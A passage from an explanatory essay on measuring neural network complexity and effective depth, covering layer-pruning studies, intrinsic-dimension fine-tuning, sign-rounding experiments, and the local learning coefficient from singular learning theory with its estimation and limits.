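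Llama-2-70B's reasoning suffered first. Its scores fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that earlier layers store most of the knowledge and later ones carry out more complicated computations. They also tested whether small errors build up when a model has to write a long answer, by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed level over a wide range of layers removed. But the full model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so the written reasoning may not have contributed much to its answers. HellaSwag is better evidence against the idea that only long answers suffer, because it doesn't require any writing.

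*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines whether retraining can undo this damage. It describes a "recovery gap" between the original and shortened models on reasoning tasks that require a written answer, under realistic limits on retraining.

### Do later layers compute anything new?

If later layers matter less, they may be repeating or refining earlier layers' work. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while it processed mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half hardly affected them and made little difference to the model's predictions for later tokens. Skipping a second-half layer still changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier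 one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token probabilities and doesn't produce intermediate results for other layers to use.

They then tested whether harder problems use more layers. If each step needs the result of the one before, a four-step question should take more depth than a two-step question. They took 20 examples at each level of difficulty and calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered, weighting each layer by its importance. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions.

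The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas as the state containing Dallas before naming Austin as its capital, and a later Claude model identified a spider before counting its legs. Both findings can be true if models fit a few steps into the first half of the network. The depth measure would also miss a model that did the extra steps within the same layers, or one that guessed on harder questions. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so the transformer design allows this.

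In a final experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The researchers conclude that the larger model stretches the same computation over more layers instead of doing something new.

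This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The best match between two models can still be poor, and two models that both read a text and then prepare a prediction should match best at similar stages even if one computes much more. The error also depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that difficult features can take up very little variance, so the linear maps could fit well while missing the features that only the larger model computes.

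*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) later found the same under-use of depth in Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and versions trained to reason at length. The under-use appeared on tasks of different difficulty. According to the paper, researchers still need more robust and better-validated measures of effective depth.

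### Adapting a model with 200 numbers

Fine-tuning provides another striking figure. In ordinary fine-tuning, every weight can change. Researchers can instead restrict the changes to a few directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the original weights, P is a fixed matrix, and z is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only z. The length of the shortest z that gives good results is called the "intrinsic dimension" of the fine-tuning task, which is different from the intrinsic dimension of activations.

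In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that adjusting only 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90% of its full performance on one task. If each number takes 32 bits, all 200 take 6,400 bits, about as much as 800 characters of plain text. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) discusses the RoBERTa result.

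The 200 numbers describe the difference between a network that had already learned a lot of English and one that applies it to a particular task. RoBERTa itself still has all 335 million weights, so it isn't necessarily simple. Urdshals and colleagues say that the relation between this dimension and the complexity of the whole model is unclear.

### Spare weights and simple functions

Removing parts of a network measures how many spare weights it has, not how simple its behaviour is. If we run two identical copies of any language model and average their outputs, we can delete one copy without any effect, but what the system computes is as complicated as ever. The function p(x) = w·|x|, whose graph is V-shaped, is much simpler, yet it has a single weight and none to spare. The percentage of layers we can remove from a model also depends on how many its builders included.

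When the design stays the same, though, the number of spare weights can indicate how hard the task is. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden units to tell two kinds of image apart. In the easy task the two kinds looked very different, and in the hard task they looked similar, such as the handwritten digits 7 and 9. Both sets of networks were highly accurate. The researchers then replaced every positive weight with +1 and every negative weight with −1. The networks trained on the easy task still worked well, but those trained on the hard task did no better than chance.

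But how fragile a network seems depends on how you simplify it. When Jankowski and colleagues deleted the smallest weights before replacing the rest with +1 or −1, the hard-task networks' performance recovered. At some levels of deletion, they even performed better than versions with the same weights deleted but the rest left at their exact values. The small weights had been harmless until rounding made them as large as the others. A failed compression may therefore show only that the method was bad.

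### How quickly good weights become rare

**Singular learning theory**, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by how precisely you have to set the weights, so you don't have to choose a compression method. A model is singular if, for example, you can change its weights in some way without changing what it computes. Neural networks are singular, as Braun and colleagues' matrix Q illustrates.

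Start from a trained network and accept any nearby weights whose loss (the error that training reduces) is at most ε higher. Call the volume of acceptable weights V(ε). As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the **local learning coefficient**, or LLC. The full formula can also include a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.

With one weight, "volume" means length. If the loss is w², it is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

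| Tolerated loss | Acceptable range when loss is w² | Acceptable range when loss is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first range 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ. For an ordinary statistical model, in which every parameter matters and the loss is shaped like a bowl, λ is half the number of parameters. A neural network's λ can be much lower than half its number of parameters.

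The LLC (λ) is connected to description length because each time you halve an already small tolerance, you need about λ more bits to specify acceptable weights. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, some code for n examples uses only about λ·log n more bits than the best possible code. For a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits.

Nobody can measure this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead take many small, noisy steps around the trained weights, with a pull that keeps the steps from wandering off. They record the average loss along the way and calculate

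λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. The noise allows larger moves in directions where the loss rises slowly. For the one-weight examples, leaving out the pull, the average rise in loss is ln n/2n when the loss is w² and ln n/4n when it is w⁴. The formula therefore gives 1/2 and 1/4, as it should.

### Using the coefficient on real networks

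The method was accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true LLC is known. Lau and colleagues then applied it to an 18-layer image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step into the next) each lowered the LLC and improved accuracy on new images. Most of the trained networks had almost no error on their training data, so training error couldn't have distinguished them.

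Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at different stages of training. They compared each model's estimated LLC with how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress. When the researchers compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

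They treat this as an independent check on the estimates, which is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. But the check is only partly independent, because storing weights with fewer bits moves each one slightly, and the LLC estimate also comes from moving the weights slightly and measuring the loss. A network that is sensitive to small changes would perform worse when stored with fewer bits and also get a high LLC estimate, even if that estimate were far from the true LLC.

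Training also doesn't match the theory. The LLC is defined at a point where no nearby weights do better, as the tolerance approaches zero, but developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling. The estimate also depends on the size of the noisy steps and the strength of the pull. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the best-understood way of training singular models is Bayesian learning, which averages over many possible weights, whereas SGD ends with one set. An LLC of 500 therefore means little by itself, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models in a shared context, such as two training runs that differ in a single setting.

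### When tidy and untidy networks score alike

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces a network, but not whether the network itself contains the tidy procedure that program uses. A one-line program can print all 10,000 entries of the addition table, so the table has low complexity even though it has no mechanism for adding. The SGD copy of the skull also has a fairly short description: the evolved network, the seed for the random starting weights, and instructions to train for 100,000 steps. Its weights are therefore only slightly more complex than those of the well-organised network it copied.

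Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract within its computing budget. A higher score can reflect worse organisation, as an experiment with the cellular automaton rule 54 suggests. A model that predicted the final row directly had to learn many patterns and what happens when they collide, and its epiplexity rose with more computing. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think it had learned to apply the eight-bit rule repeatedly. Here a collection of shortcuts scored higher than the general procedure, but a network that had learned many unrelated subjects well would also score high.

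Removing layers comes closest to measuring how much of a network is used, though only for the tasks researchers test. It is a poor guide to how the network is organised, because a patchwork of special-case rules can survive damage better than a general procedure, as the two adding programs showed.

The LLC measures an amount, the number of independent conditions the weights must meet, but it sometimes detects fracture as well. For the V-shaped graph, the version with one shared weight has an LLC of 1/2. The version with separate weights a and b for the two arms has an LLC of 1, because both weights have to be right. But if the arms had different slopes, any network that produced the graph would need two independent settings, so 1 would be the lowest possible LLC. To interpret the score, you would have to know in advance how much the task requires, and nobody knows that for language.

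Even that knowledge wouldn't be enough to detect entanglement. Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, draws the same V by setting a = u + v and b = u − v. Raising u makes both arms steeper, while no single weight does this in the network with separate weights. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables like this one never changes the LLC, so both networks have an LLC of 1. To tell them apart, you would need something like the weight sweeps that Kumar and colleagues ran on the skulls.
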